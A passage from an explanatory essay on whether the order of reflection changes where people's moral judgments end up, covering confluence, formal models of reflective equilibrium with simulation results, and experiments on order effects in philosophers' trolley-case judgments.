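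Computer scientists call a step-by-step process confluent if, whenever two sequences of steps lead from the same start to different places, further steps can bring them back together. If a confluent process also always stops, every order of steps from a given start ends in the same place. In arithmetic, for example, (11 + 9) × (2 + 4) comes to 120 whichever bracket one evaluates first.

A long process has too many possible pairs of sequences to check them all. Newman's lemma, proved by the mathematician Max Newman in 1942, makes this unnecessary for a process that always stops. It is enough to check that any two single steps from the same place can lead back to a common place. Drawing out the implications of a fixed, finite list of judgments passes this test, since adding one implication never prevents the person from adding another. Giving up judgments to remove conflicts usually fails it.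 In the unweighted cycle, someone can drop the preference for A over B or the one for B over C. Either step removes the cycle, so the process stops there and the two results remain different.

A rule that settles each conflict doesn't guarantee confluence either. Suppose someone accepts these three judgments, and is surest of the first and least sure of the last:

1. Lying is always wrong.
2. It is right to lie to a friend to spare their feelings.
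3. Friends always owe each other the truth, however painful.

The second judgment conflicts with the first and the third, which are compatible with each other. The person's rule is to take any two conflicting judgments and give up the one they are less sure of. If they start with the first two, they give up the second, and no conflict remains. If they start with the last two, they give up the third, which is their belief about what friends owe each other. They then have to give up the second as well, because it conflicts with the first. They end up without the third judgment even though they no longer hold the one it conflicted with.

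They can avoid this by starting over with no judgments and adding them back from the surest to the least sure, skipping any that conflict with those already added. This keeps the first and third judgments. Haret and Wallner's procedure for preferences works in much the same way. This method still goes step by step, but the person's own ranking fixes the order, so a facilitator can't change the result by raising one conflict before another. If two judgments rank equally, someone has to decide which to add first or agree to drop both.

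Newman's condition that the process must stop also matters. Suppose someone is wavering over a job offer. When leaning towards it, they may accept or start leaning against it. When leaning against it, they may decline or start leaning towards it again. From either leaning, both next steps can still lead to the same decision, because a person who has changed their mind can change it back. Yet they may end up either accepting or declining. Checking single steps therefore isn't enough when reflection lets people restore judgments they have given up, as reflective equilibrium does, because it can go back and forth in the same way.

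### Keeping only what every repair shares

Another option is not to choose between repairs, which Marcelo Arenas, Leopoldo Bertossi and Jan Chomicki proposed for databases in 1999. They call an answer consistent if it holds in every minimal repair, as *Answer Sets for Consistent Query Answering in Inconsistent Databases* explains. Suppose a database lists two salaries for one employee, although its rules allow only one, and a single salary for another. Each minimal repair deletes one of the two conflicting entries, so the database can still report the second employee's salary but not the first's.

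This is attractive to someone helping a person with their values because it never favours one repair over another. But it can leave the person with very few judgments. In the unweighted cycle, the three smallest repairs give the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each original preference holds in two of these rankings and fails in the third, so the repairs share no preference between any two options. Similarly, none of the three trolley judgments survives in every repair, so the person has no verdict on either case.

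A cautious person, who keeps only the judgments that all minimal repairs share, still has to define "minimal". If every maximal consistent subset counts as a minimal repair, the person keeps nothing, because the four such subsets of the original five judgments about national service have no judgment in common. If only the repairs that give up the fewest judgments count, two remain, and the person keeps the three judgments they share: that national service reduces youth crime, that reducing crime would justify it, and that it is justifiable.

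*Dealing with Inconsistency for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2025), a survey of related methods, describes some less cautious alternatives. A "brave" method accepts anything that holds in at least one repair, but in the cycle this means accepting both A over B and B over A. Another approach considers only preferred repairs, chosen using information about which entries are more reliable. In a database, that information might come from knowing which source is usually right, but for a person's values it has to come from how sure they are of each judgment or how much each matters to them. This approach therefore needs the weights again.

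### Who sets the weights

Repairing all conflicts at once can remove the influence of order. The same judgments, weights, measure of change and rule for ties always produce the same result, and someone else can check it. A facilitator can also rerun the repair with other weights to see which conclusions stay the same. This is better than a conversation in which nobody knows what a different order would have produced.

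But someone has to choose those settings. If the person does, the result may reflect what they care about, provided they can report it reliably. If a helper or software designer does, that choice can determine the endpoint just as the order of questions did. The person may find this influence harder to notice, because few people would recognize the choice between squared and absolute changes as a choice about their values.

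Whoever chooses the questions also influences the ranking. If nobody asks the person to compare C with A, they report only that they prefer A to B and B to C, and every method in this section ranks the options A, B, C. The order in which the person enters their preferences can also still matter if the program uses it to break ties. Suppose the program resolves the unweighted cycle by keeping the first two preferences entered. It will then rank the options A, B, C for someone who started with A over B and B over C, but B, C, A for someone who started with B over C and C over A.

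## Adjusting principles and judgments to each other

Someone who repairs a list of judgments only has to make it consistent. In reflective equilibrium, they also look for principles that explain the judgments, and may give up a judgment that contradicts none of the others because no good principle supports it. Principles can help them choose between possible repairs, but they also have to balance simplicity against fit, since a simple principle may fit fewer of their judgments than a complicated one. Critics have long objected that the process can reach different results, and since 2021 philosophers have built computer models precise enough to test this.

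### Narrow and wide versions

Rawls allowed only considered judgments into the process, which excludes any that people make with hesitation or when they stand to gain from the answer. This selection can already affect the endpoint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with far-right views who feels some attraction to equality and liberty but has little confidence in it. If they leave out their hesitant judgments, they may lose the ones most likely to change their mind.

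In narrow reflective equilibrium, the person finds principles that match the judgments they started with and makes only minor changes. Freivogel's doctoral thesis *Virtuously Circular* (2023) shows how little this might require. If the judgments are consistent, the person can call a few of them principles, derive the rest from those, and stop. If they are inconsistent, the person first drops just enough of them to remove the conflict.

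Adjusting principles and judgments to each other can make them consistent but still mistaken. In an example from Stich and Nisbett (1980), a gambler believes that an outcome becomes more likely the longer it has failed to occur. The gambler bets on 23 at roulette because it has not come up for a long time. The bet fits the principle, but the principle is false because each spin is independent of the last.

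In wide reflective equilibrium, the person also considers rival principles, arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics. Probability theory, for example, would upset the gambler's equilibrium. Norman Daniels, who developed the wide version in 1979, required the background theories to draw partly on different judgments from those the principles already explain, because otherwise the same judgment would support a principle twice.

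Ideally, the person would consider every plausible principle and every relevant argument, but Rawls doubted that anyone could. In practice, people consider only some of them, in some order. In 2021, Slavny and colleagues proposed a "directed" version of the method that suggests a sequence for working through thought experiments. This makes the sequence explicit, but a different one might still lead to different conclusions.

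### Why reflection may not lead to one place

Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, distinguish several ways people can reach different equilibria. People may have different aims or background theories, or start with different judgments. Path dependence arises when they share all of these but reach different equilibria because they carry out the process differently.

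Daniel Bonevac (2004) and Tristram McPherson (2015) both argue that reflective equilibrium is path-dependent. According to Freivogel, their reasons are that the order of operations can matter and that the method often permits more than one adjustment. Bonevac draws on belief revision theory, in which the order of revisions can change the result. Beisbart and Brun trace this problem to people's limited time and ability. People have to decide which conflict to address first without working out where every other order would lead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McPherson worries that a path-dependent procedure can't tell people what to believe, or gives them an arbitrary answer.

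*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) gives the example of someone who believes that average well-being should be as high as possible, then hears an argument that eugenics could raise it. They find the conclusion plainly wrong. They can overrule that reaction, change the principle, restrict the cases it covers, or put the question off. Two people who agreed on everything up to this point could respond differently, and both would be following the method correctly.

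A person with unlimited time could try every order and keep the best result. That would remove the part of the problem that comes from limited ability. But if two results were equally good, even this person would have to choose between them arbitrarily.

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) make a different argument, that reflective equilibrium is too weak to justify a view. Even if each person would reach a single equilibrium, which Kelly and McGrath grant for the sake of argument, people with different starting points could reach different ones. One might expect a good method to lead rational people to agree if they follow it flawlessly. Kelly and McGrath also imagine someone who calmly and confidently judges that killing at random is morally required. This person could satisfy the method by adjusting their principles to fit that judgment, but would hardly be justified. Kelly and McGrath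 conclude that people should start only from judgments they are already justified in holding.

Defenders reply that nobody can sort judgments this way in advance without relying on moral and epistemic standards, which are also open to revision. They expect the wider process to expose bad judgments, though they accept that it may fail with someone who will not give up a belief in random killing whatever the arguments. Removing path dependence would not answer Kelly and McGrath's objection, because a process could allow each person only one endpoint and still preserve an appalling initial judgment.

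### A model of the process

These arguments are hard to settle while the method is only loosely described. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turns it into a procedure that a computer can run. The model contains a fixed list of sentences about a topic and the valid arguments that connect them. A person's commitments are the sentences they accept, and the person may leave some questions open. The person's theory is a consistent set of sentences that serve as principles.

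The model scores each combination of commitments C and theory T, given the initial commitments C₀:

Z(C, T | C₀) = α_A · A(C, T) + α_S · S(T) + α_F · F(C | C₀)

The weights α are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The three measures are:

- Account, A, is how well the theory fits the commitments. With n questions, A = 1 − (d/n)². The total d adds 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or doesn't imply, and 0.3 for each implication of the theory on which the person has no view.
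- Systematicity, S, rewards theories that derive a lot from a few principles. With p principles that imply m sentences, including themselves, S = 1 − ((p − 1)/m)². A theory with one principle always scores 1.
- Faithfulness, F, is how far the person has kept their initial commitments. F = 1 − (e/n)², where e is the number they have since dropped or denied. New commitments cost nothing.

The person first picks the theory with the highest Z given their commitments, then picks the commitments with the highest Z given that theory. They alternate until neither step changes anything. The final state is a full equilibrium if no other state has a higher Z and the person accepts exactly what the theory implies.

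The process always stops. The person keeps the current theory or set of commitments if it is among the best available, so every change raises Z. They can therefore never return to an earlier state, and a finite list of sentences allows only finitely many states. This rules out the endless wavering that is possible when people can restore judgments they have given up, but it doesn't guarantee that the process always stops in the same place.

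### The trolley cases in the model

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the model with four sentences from Tanja Rechnitzer's reconstruction of Thomson's 2008 paper:

1. A judge may not have an innocent person framed and executed, even if rioters will otherwise kill five hostages.
2. The bystander in Switch may divert the trolley.
3. The bystander in Push must not push the man.
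4. A person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone else.

The fourth sentence implies the first and third and rules out the second. The person starts by accepting the first three, which are consistent, and has no view on the fourth. The weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

The person could treat the three verdicts as separate principles or adopt the fourth sentence as a single general principle. The model's formulas give these scores:

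| Theory | Commitments | A | S | F | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three verdicts | The original three | 0.994 | 0.750 | 1 | 0.909 |
| General principle | The original three | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
| General principle | Add the principle, still allow diverting | 0.938 | 1 | 1 | 0.966 |
| General principle | Add the principle, no view on diverting | 0.994 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.991 |
| General principle | Add the principle, condemn diverting | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |

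The first two rows compare theories against the same commitments. The general principle fits the original judgments less well but is simpler, so it scores higher. The person then adjusts their commitments to it, and condemning the diversion gives the highest score. No other theory scores better with these commitments, so the process stops in a full equilibrium. The person has reached Thomson's later view by reversing a judgment that was consistent with everything else they accepted.

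Moving from three verdicts to the general principle lowers account by 0.1 and raises systematicity by 0.25. The general principle therefore scores higher than the three verdicts only if systematicity has more than 0.4 times the weight of account. Here it has about 0.64 times the weight, so the general principle scores higher.

Freivogel also ran simulations with weights of 0.55, 0.20 and 0.25. Under those weights, the person in the trolley example would choose the three verdicts as their theory, reject the general principle and stop with a score of 0.950. They would score 0.984 if they accepted the general principle and condemned the diversion, but that would require changing their theory and their commitments together, and the model changes only one at a time.

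With these weights, the endpoint also depends on whether the person revises the theory or their judgments first. The model always revises the theory first. Suppose the person instead begins with the general principle, perhaps because a facilitator proposed it, and first revises their judgments to fit. They will condemn the diversion, reach 0.984 and have no reason to change the theory afterwards. A facilitator who asks "What principle would explain your judgments?" could lead this person to a different endpoint from one who asks "Which of your judgments fit this principle?" With Freivogel's original weights, both questions lead to the same endpoint.

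### What the simulations found

Freivogel ran the main simulations with the original weights on 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments, each connecting seven sentences. Each set had two random starting points, making 26,000 set-ups. Of these, 13,621 reached at least one full equilibrium. Of those, 10,440 (77%) reached only one, and the other 23% could reach different full equilibria from the same starting point.

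Different starting points were much less likely to lead to the same view. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of those pairs (27%) it was the same one. Reflection did make views more compatible, meaning that someone could hold both without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% to 31%, but 17% of the pairs that were compatible at the start ended up incompatible.

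Freivogel also tested the charge that reflective equilibrium can justify anything. With seven questions, each of which a person can answer yes or no or leave open, there are 2,186 possible starting points, not counting the one with no answers. Freivogel ran all of them for 30 sets of arguments. A median of 870 starting points per set reached a full equilibrium, and the median number of different endpoints was 22. Reflection therefore ruled out most combinations of views, but in all 30 sets, every question was answered yes in at least one endpoint and no in at least one other.

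The number of endpoints depended heavily on the weights:

| Weights for A, S and F | Starting points with only one endpoint | Pairs with the same endpoint | Median number of endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 16 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 22 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 78% | 31% | 32 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 79% | 24% | 33 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 55 |

There are fewer endpoints when people give more weight to simple theories. Giving more weight to keeping their initial judgments preserves more of their original differences. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method should fix these weights, whether they should depend on the topic, or whether each person may choose their own.

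The 77% figure may overstate how reliable reflection is. It excludes the nearly half of set-ups that never reached a full equilibrium, and Freivogel chose the main weights because they often produced full equilibria. The arguments were random and involved only seven sentences, whereas Rechnitzer's application of the method to a precautionary principle involved more than a hundred elements. Freivogel expects ties, and therefore different endpoints, to be more common in problems of that size.

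### Where order enters the model

The 23% share of starting points with several endpoints also doesn't measure the effect of taking questions one by one. At each step, the model compares whole theories or whole sets of commitments, so there is no series of small changes whose order could matter. Freivogel notes that ties are the only source of path dependence in the model. When several options share the highest score and the current one is not among them, the model picks one at random.

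Beisbart and colleagues give an example of a tie. Someone accepts five judgments. One principle implies the first three and contradicts the fourth, while another implies the last three and contradicts the second. By symmetry, neither principle is better. In the first step, the best theories are the first principle plus the fifth judgment and the second principle plus the first judgment. Whichever theory the person picks, they later drop the added judgment and keep only the principle.

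The model keeps the current theory unless another is better, so a person who starts with one of the theories tied for best will stay with it. A facilitator who suggested that theory would decide where the person ends up without giving them any reason to prefer it to the others.

The model compares whole positions by checking every possibility at each step, which people can't do. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a version that changes at most one commitment at a time. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) describes a piecemeal version by Richard Lohse, who used it to study whether citizens with different moral doctrines would come to share a conception of justice. He found this more likely when more of the doctrines implied that conception. His study concerns agreement between people with different starting points, so it doesn't show how often one person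 would reach a different position by taking the same questions in another order.

### Revising one case at a time

Baumgaertner and Lassiter modelled people who consider cases one by one. Each case has five yes-or-no features. A person's rule consists of a central example and a tolerance, which is how far a case may differ from the example and still count as acceptable. The person also has intuitions about some cases. When an intuition conflicts with the rule, they can change the example or the tolerance, suppress the intuition, or postpone the case. They never reopen a verdict, much like the person in List's procedure.

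A simplified example shows how order can matter under these rules. Suppose someone's model of an acceptable lie is small, harmless, kind and told to a friend, and they accept any lie that lacks at most one of these four features. They intuitively accept a large, harmless lie told to a stranger out of kindness, but have no intuition about a small, harmless lie told to a stranger for convenience. Both lies lack two of the features.

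The order in which the person considers the two lies determines whether they accept both or neither. If they consider the kind lie first, they loosen the rule to allow two missing features, and then accept the convenient lie as well. If they consider the convenient lie first, they reject it under the original rule. They can't later loosen the rule to accept the kind lie without also accepting the convenient one, so they suppress their intuition and reject the kind lie too.

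Ten simulated people reflected separately on all 32 cases. When they started with different rules, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. Starting with the same rule reduced the divergence, but people with more intuitions still diverged more, because they had another choice to make at each conflict. Even when they saw the cases in the same order, small random differences in how they handled conflicts made them diverge, and seeing the cases in different orders made them diverge more. A shared starting rule did more than a shared order to bring their final rules close together.

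Some of this divergence comes from the design of the simulations. Baumgaertner and Lassiter kept verdicts fixed to ensure that every simulated person reached an equilibrium, but people who could reopen verdicts might undo some of the effects of order. The intuitions were also random in most of the simulations, while real people's intuitions usually have some pattern. When Baumgaertner and Lassiter tied the intuitions to one key feature, the simulated people agreed more often, but only if they had few intuitions.

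In a later model, which Brun and colleagues summarize, Baumgaertner and Lassiter let people tell each other their verdicts. Each verdict set a precedent that others took into account, especially when their own rule and intuition disagreed. The more connections people had, the more likely they were to settle on the same principle. But people who follow each other's precedents may agree on a view that few of them would have reached alone.

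### Replies to the objection

Many defenders accept that there can be several equilibria but deny that this is a problem. Beisbart and Brun argue that any theory of justification for people with limited abilities will face the same difficulty. Their example is quantum mechanics, whose rival interpretations each do better by some standards and worse by others. Physicists may be unable to settle on one, but that is no reason to look for a new theory of justification. T. M. Scanlon similarly holds that if two conflicting views are equally justified, the result is pluralism, not relativism.

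This is a good answer to the claim that different endpoints make the method worthless. It works especially well for ties, where neither option is better. It is less convincing when a person would have preferred another endpoint had they found it, as in the trolley example that stopped at 0.950 when 0.984 was possible. Pluralism also doesn't make the order of questions harmless. If two endpoints are equally justified, a facilitator can steer someone to either one, and checking whether the person's view is justified won't reveal the steering. Whether one endpoint could be closer to the person's true values is a separate question.

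Daniels hoped that wider background theories would reduce disagreement. He thought that disputes about such theories might be easier to handle than disputes about moral judgments, and that people who shared the theories would have the same reasons to revise their views. Carson Strong objected in 2010 that background theories can rest on bias and historical accident too. Philosophers also disagree widely about them. For a person reflecting alone, more theories mean more evidence against a bad judgment, but also more to consider and more orders in which to consider it. Background theories from psychology can help with this problem directly, because someone who knows that order affects judgment can try to compensate.

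Folke Tersman argued in 1993 that the more tightly people's views fit together, the less likely it is that one person could be justified in believing a claim and another in denying it. In Freivogel's simulations, full equilibria existed on both sides of every question, which counts against a strong version of this argument. But the simulations used sets of seven sentences, which are far less interconnected than a person's whole outlook, and Tersman's argument depends on those connections.

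Another reply is that people should keep reflecting after they discover they disagree. Scanlon suggests asking whether their paths separated in their starting judgments, in later revisions, or in the principles each person considered. If one of them made a worse decision at that point, that person has a reason to revise it. Sem de Maagt objects that if the method includes every further consideration in this way, it becomes no more than reasoning about the subject in general.

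Brun and colleagues describe a more specific proposal from Tersman. People should stop using a judgment as a starting point when they learn that an equally capable person disagrees with it. This removes some of the judgments that lead people to radically different equilibria. But Tersman acknowledges that a person with fewer starting judgments has less basis for choosing between theories, so several equilibria are more likely to fit.

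Scanlon's and Tersman's proposals both apply only when there is a disagreement. A person who has reflected once, alone or with a facilitator, sees only the endpoint they reached. To find out whether they could have reached another, they would have to go back to their original judgments and work through the questions in a different order, without letting their first conclusion guide them.

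## Order effects in the moral judgments of philosophers and others

Experimenters give two groups of similar people the same questions in different orders. The order gap is the difference in how often the two groups reach a given conclusion. Much of the evidence comes from the trolley cases, and some comes from professional philosophers, whom one might expect to have settled their views on these cases long ago.

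### Philosophers' verdicts and principles

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, compared professional philosophers with other academics and with non-academics. The philosophers had graduate degrees in philosophy, and 91 of them had a PhD and a specialization or competence in ethics. Participants rated one case at a time on a seven-point scale from "extremely morally good" to "extremely morally bad". Some pairs of cases resembled Switch and Push. Others concerned moral luck, such as one drunk driver who hits a tree and another who hits a girl. A third kind compared doing harm with failing to help, such as snatching a drowning person's life vest and not offering them one.

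Order affected judgments of all three kinds of pair, and by about as much for philosophers as for everyone else. These are the shares of each group that gave both trolley cases the same rating:

| Group | Switch first | Push first | Order gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% | 15 points |
| Other academics | 55% | 71% | 16 points |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% | 19 points |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% | 25 points |

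The differences between the groups' gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

After all the cases, participants answered a question about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harm as a means is morally worse than harm as a side effect. The doctrine goes back at least to Thomas Aquinas, and philosophers often illustrate it with two bombers. Under the doctrine, a bomber who kills civilians to terrorize the enemy acts worse than one who destroys a factory knowing that civilians nearby will die, even if the same number of people die. Participants judged whether using one person's death as a means to save several is morally better than, worse than or the same as saving several with one death as a side effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman counted "worse" as endorsing the doctrine.

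In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), Schwitzgebel reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when they had seen Switch first, compared with 46% when they had seen Push first. Both groups had read the same cases by then, so the order apparently affected their endorsement of a general principle as well as their verdicts on the cases.

Schwitzgebel thinks that some of these philosophers reached verdicts that depended partly on order, then endorsed a principle that fitted those verdicts. One would expect a philosopher to start from the principle instead. Someone who has approved of diverting the trolley and condemned pushing the man needs a reason to treat the cases differently, unlike someone who has rated both acts equally bad, and the doctrine of double effect provides one. The principle they choose may then affect their views on bombing and many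 other issues that the experiment never mentioned.

The effect was larger when the order of the moral luck cases also varied. Among philosophers who saw both pairs in the orders that encourage people to distinguish between cases, 70% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% of those who saw both pairs in the opposite orders. The figures for ethics PhDs were 62% and 29%. Moral luck has nothing to do with means and side effects, so philosophers picking the principle that fitted their trolley verdicts can't fully explain this result. They may have become more or less willing to draw moral distinctions in general.

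Order also influenced whether philosophers endorsed a principle about moral luck, but not whether they endorsed one about acts and omissions. The reverse was true of non-philosophers. Schwitzgebel suspects that many non-philosophers did not connect the doctrine of double effect with the trolley cases they had read much earlier. If so, order did not influence their view of the doctrine, but only because they did not try to make their principles match their verdicts.

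### More reflection and more expertise

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tried to eliminate the order effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, from departments they had not contacted before. Everyone judged Switch and one other case, which was Push for half of them and Drop for the rest. In Drop, someone pulls a lever to drop a person into the trolley's path. The person pulling the lever uses the victim as a means, as in Push, but makes no physical contact.

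Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides, variants of the case and other ways of describing it, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They spent about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the others.

The order of the cases still affected people's judgments. Of the participants who judged Push and Switch, 24% rated them alike when Switch came first and 45% when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% when Switch came first and 70% when Drop came first. People who had been told to reflect were less likely to rate the cases alike in either order, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that reflection reduced the order effect. A minute and a half is short by the standards of philosophy, though, so the experiment did not test the effect of sustained work on the problem.

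The gap was not detectably smaller among philosophers who said they already knew the trolley problem and the doctrine (77% of the philosophers), had held a stable opinion on them (40%), or had expertise (20%) than among other philosophers. Among professors specializing in ethics, the share who rated the cases alike rose from 26% with Switch first to 56% with Push or Drop first. Among the remaining philosophers, it rose from 42% to 52%. Only 99 specialists were in that comparison, so the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

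Wording also affected philosophers' choices. On the disease problem and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were worded in terms of deaths, and 32% chose it when they were worded in terms of people saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%.

### The result that did not replicate

The 2015 study did not reproduce the effect on the doctrine of double effect. Among philosophers, 59% endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing Push or Drop first. This three-point difference is in the opposite direction from the original 16-point effect, and the margin of error rules out an effect that large.

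The two studies differed in ways that might explain this. In 2015, participants answered the disease and nuclear questions between the trolley cases and the question about the doctrine. The 2015 study also had no moral luck cases, half the participants saw Drop instead of Push, and half were instructed to reflect. Only 66 philosophers were in conditions close to the original and had not heard of the earlier research. Among them, 55% endorsed the doctrine with Switch first and 54% with Push first, but the group is too small to rule out the original effect.

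The cases people read still influenced their principles. Non-philosophers were more likely to endorse the doctrine after Push (60%) than after Drop (50%), although the doctrine treats the two cases alike. Philosophers showed a smaller difference in the same direction, which could be chance. But reading Drop instead of Push made philosophers more likely to answer that harming someone face to face is better than harming them less personally (32% against 22%).

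So the evidence that order changes verdicts is much stronger than the evidence that it changes principles. The effect on verdicts replicated in a new, larger sample. Evidence for the effect on principles comes mainly from the 2012 study, and that effect may depend on what else people read before the question.

### Why the effect is lopsided

Order affects Switch much more than Push. In 2015, the average rating of Switch, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. The average for Push was 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second. People who have condemned pushing often go on to condemn diverting, but few who have approved of diverting go on to approve of pushing.

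Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel noticed the same pattern in earlier experiments (*Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, 2011). In a 2008 study by Lanteri and colleagues, 94% of participants found diverting the trolley acceptable when they judged it first, and 78% when they judged it after Push. Just under half accepted pushing, whichever case came first.

Wiegmann and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 50 participants in Göttingen. They placed three intermediate cases between Push and the standard switch case, so that each case differed only a little from the next. Half the participants started with Push and half with the standard case. All participants rated from 1 to 6 whether the person in the story should act. A separate group of 100 students had each rated a single case.

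| Case | Rated alone | Standard case first | Push first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Trap | 3.40 | 3.24 | 2.12 |
| Redirect | 4.15 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Run Over | 4.40 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Standard | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 |

Starting with the standard case left every rating close to what people gave when they saw one case alone, but starting with Push lowered the ratings of all the other cases. Of the 25 people who began with the standard case, 17 approved of acting in it, while 17 of the 25 who began with Push disapproved of acting in the standard case. Wiegmann and colleagues think the effect was unusually large because the small steps between cases made it hard to see any case as fundamentally different from the one before, but they did not test this by varying the size of the steps. If they are right, a conversation that moves gradually from one example to the next may influence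 people more than one that jumps between them.

List's model does not predict this pattern, because in the model an early verdict on either case can decide the other. Of the 17 people who approved of the standard case, 11 had switched to disapproval by the time they reached Push. They seem to have kept the judgment they felt surest of and stopped treating the cases as similar. A facilitator who controlled the order of the cases could therefore make people less willing to divert the trolley, but could do little to make them more willing to push.

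Wiegmann and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that people look for a reason when they forbid something but not when they permit it. Someone who forbids pushing may think "you must not kill an innocent person", which also rules out diverting. Someone who permits diverting may not form any rule to apply to later cases. The other is that Push provokes a strong emotional reaction that later reasoning hardly changes, while diverting provokes no comparable feeling. Both could be true, and the ratings don't distinguish them.

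Counterexamples may also play a part. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) gave people a dilemma in which almost everyone judges it wrong to do what produces the most good. This one case weakened participants' otherwise strong endorsement of a utilitarian principle. Cases also have unequal influence for a logical reason, since one case in which saving the greater number is wrong refutes the claim that it is always right, while no single case can prove that claim. Someone who considers Push first may lose confidence in a principle that would have supported diverting the trolley.

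However, the asymmetry is not universal. The order effects in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's two pairs of cases about acts and omissions went in opposite directions, and Schwitzgebel acknowledges that this limits what he and Cushman can conclude from these cases.

Order may also have influenced philosophy itself. In Thomson's Loop case, the side track rejoins the main one, so the trolley would still reach the five if the body of the workman on the side track did not stop it. His death is therefore a means of saving them, and Thomson used the widespread approval of turning the trolley to cast doubt on the doctrine of double effect. Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues (2011), in *Putting the Trolley in Order*, found that people's judgments of Loop depend on the context in which they see it. Michael Otsuka has speculated that philosophers might have condemned turning the trolley in Loop if they had first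 met such a case alongside Push instead of Switch. In a preliminary look at published papers, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no strong relationship between the order in which authors present the trolley cases and the views they defend.

### Are these effects mistakes?

Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, finds the 2012 results puzzling. A philosopher who has taught the trolley problem for years should be able to report their usual answer whatever case came before, even if order influenced them when they first thought about the problem. Since order did affect participants' answers, Rini looks for an explanation that would not discredit philosophical expertise. Some participants may not have been real philosophers or may not have paid attention. Others may never have formed a settled view, or may know that their reactions vary and avoid relying on them in their work.

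Schwitzgebel considers the first two explanations unlikely, because most of the philosophers joined the study through emails that department heads forwarded, and they typically spent more than half a minute on a case. He and Cushman designed the 2015 study partly to test the other two. People who said their opinions were stable were no less affected by order, which suggests that philosophers are poor judges of how stable their opinions are. Rini replied that few professionals like to call their opinions unstable, so their answers about stability may not mean much.

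Rini also points out that most philosophers may have been unaffected, since even the largest gap on the doctrine was 42 points. But that gap is only a minimum for the share of philosophers affected, because any shifts in opposite directions would partly cancel out.

Horne and Livengood, in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, question whether order effects show that judgments are unreliable. They distinguish effects on answers people give before they have seen everything from effects that remain afterward. Someone who rates Switch lower after reading Push may have learned something from Push, for example that diverting the trolley also kills an innocent man. Horne and Livengood add that order also affects perception, and nobody takes that as a reason to stop trusting their eyes.

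Schwitzgebel answers that experts were unlikely to learn anything new from a short questionnaire about familiar cases. He adds that the question about the doctrine came after all the cases, so the effect on it meets even Horne and Livengood's stricter standard. This is a good reply for the 2012 data, but it relies on the finding that did not replicate. The more reliable finding concerns ratings that people gave as they went through the cases, and for non-experts it could partly reflect learning.

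Jeremy Pierce, a reader of Schwitzgebel's blog, raised a different objection, which was that looking for a principle that fits one's verdicts is a respectable method in ethics and half of reflective equilibrium. Schwitzgebel accepts that people may reach a true principle this way, but he worries that they would have reached another if the cases had come in a different order, for reasons they would not endorse.

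More recent work suggests that philosophers are susceptible to some framing effects but not others. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople in a preregistered study. In one case, a man could divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Laypeople answered differently depending on whether the question mentioned saving the five or killing the fisherman, but philosophers' answers did not differ significantly. Wording like that of the disease problem influenced both groups. An earlier study had reported that philosophers judge their own actions differently from other people's, but neither group showed this bias.

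### Whether the shift would last

Each participant in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's studies saw a pair of cases in only one order, so the order gap is a difference between groups and doesn't show who would have answered differently in the other order. The studies also measured opinions within a single sitting. Horne and Livengood doubt that reading two cases has a lasting effect on a philosopher's beliefs, and Schwitzgebel agrees. He thinks philosophers' opinions move one way on one occasion and another way on the next. In the experiments by Horne and colleagues, people's support for the utilitarian principle stayed weaker for several hours, but that is far from a settled change of values.

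Nobody told the participants about the order effect or showed them how people answer in the other order. When another blog reader, Aaron Maltais, suggested doing so, Schwitzgebel was unsure whether the information would make people correct for the effect or strengthen it by making them more anxious to be consistent. The instruction to consider other versions of a case came closest to such a test, and it did not narrow the gap.

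Nor did the experimenters point out conflicts between a person's verdicts and ask the person which to keep. Barak Corren et al. (2016) note that researchers have exhaustively studied what causes each kind of moral judgment but know surprisingly little about how people reconcile conflicting ones.

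## How the method of asking shapes a preference, and what people do when shown the conflict

Psychologists and economists who study gambling found that people rank the same two bets differently depending on whether they choose between them or put a price on each. Later, they began showing people conflicts in their own answers and asking what, if anything, they wanted to change, which the trolley experimenters did not do.

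### Choosing a bet and pricing it

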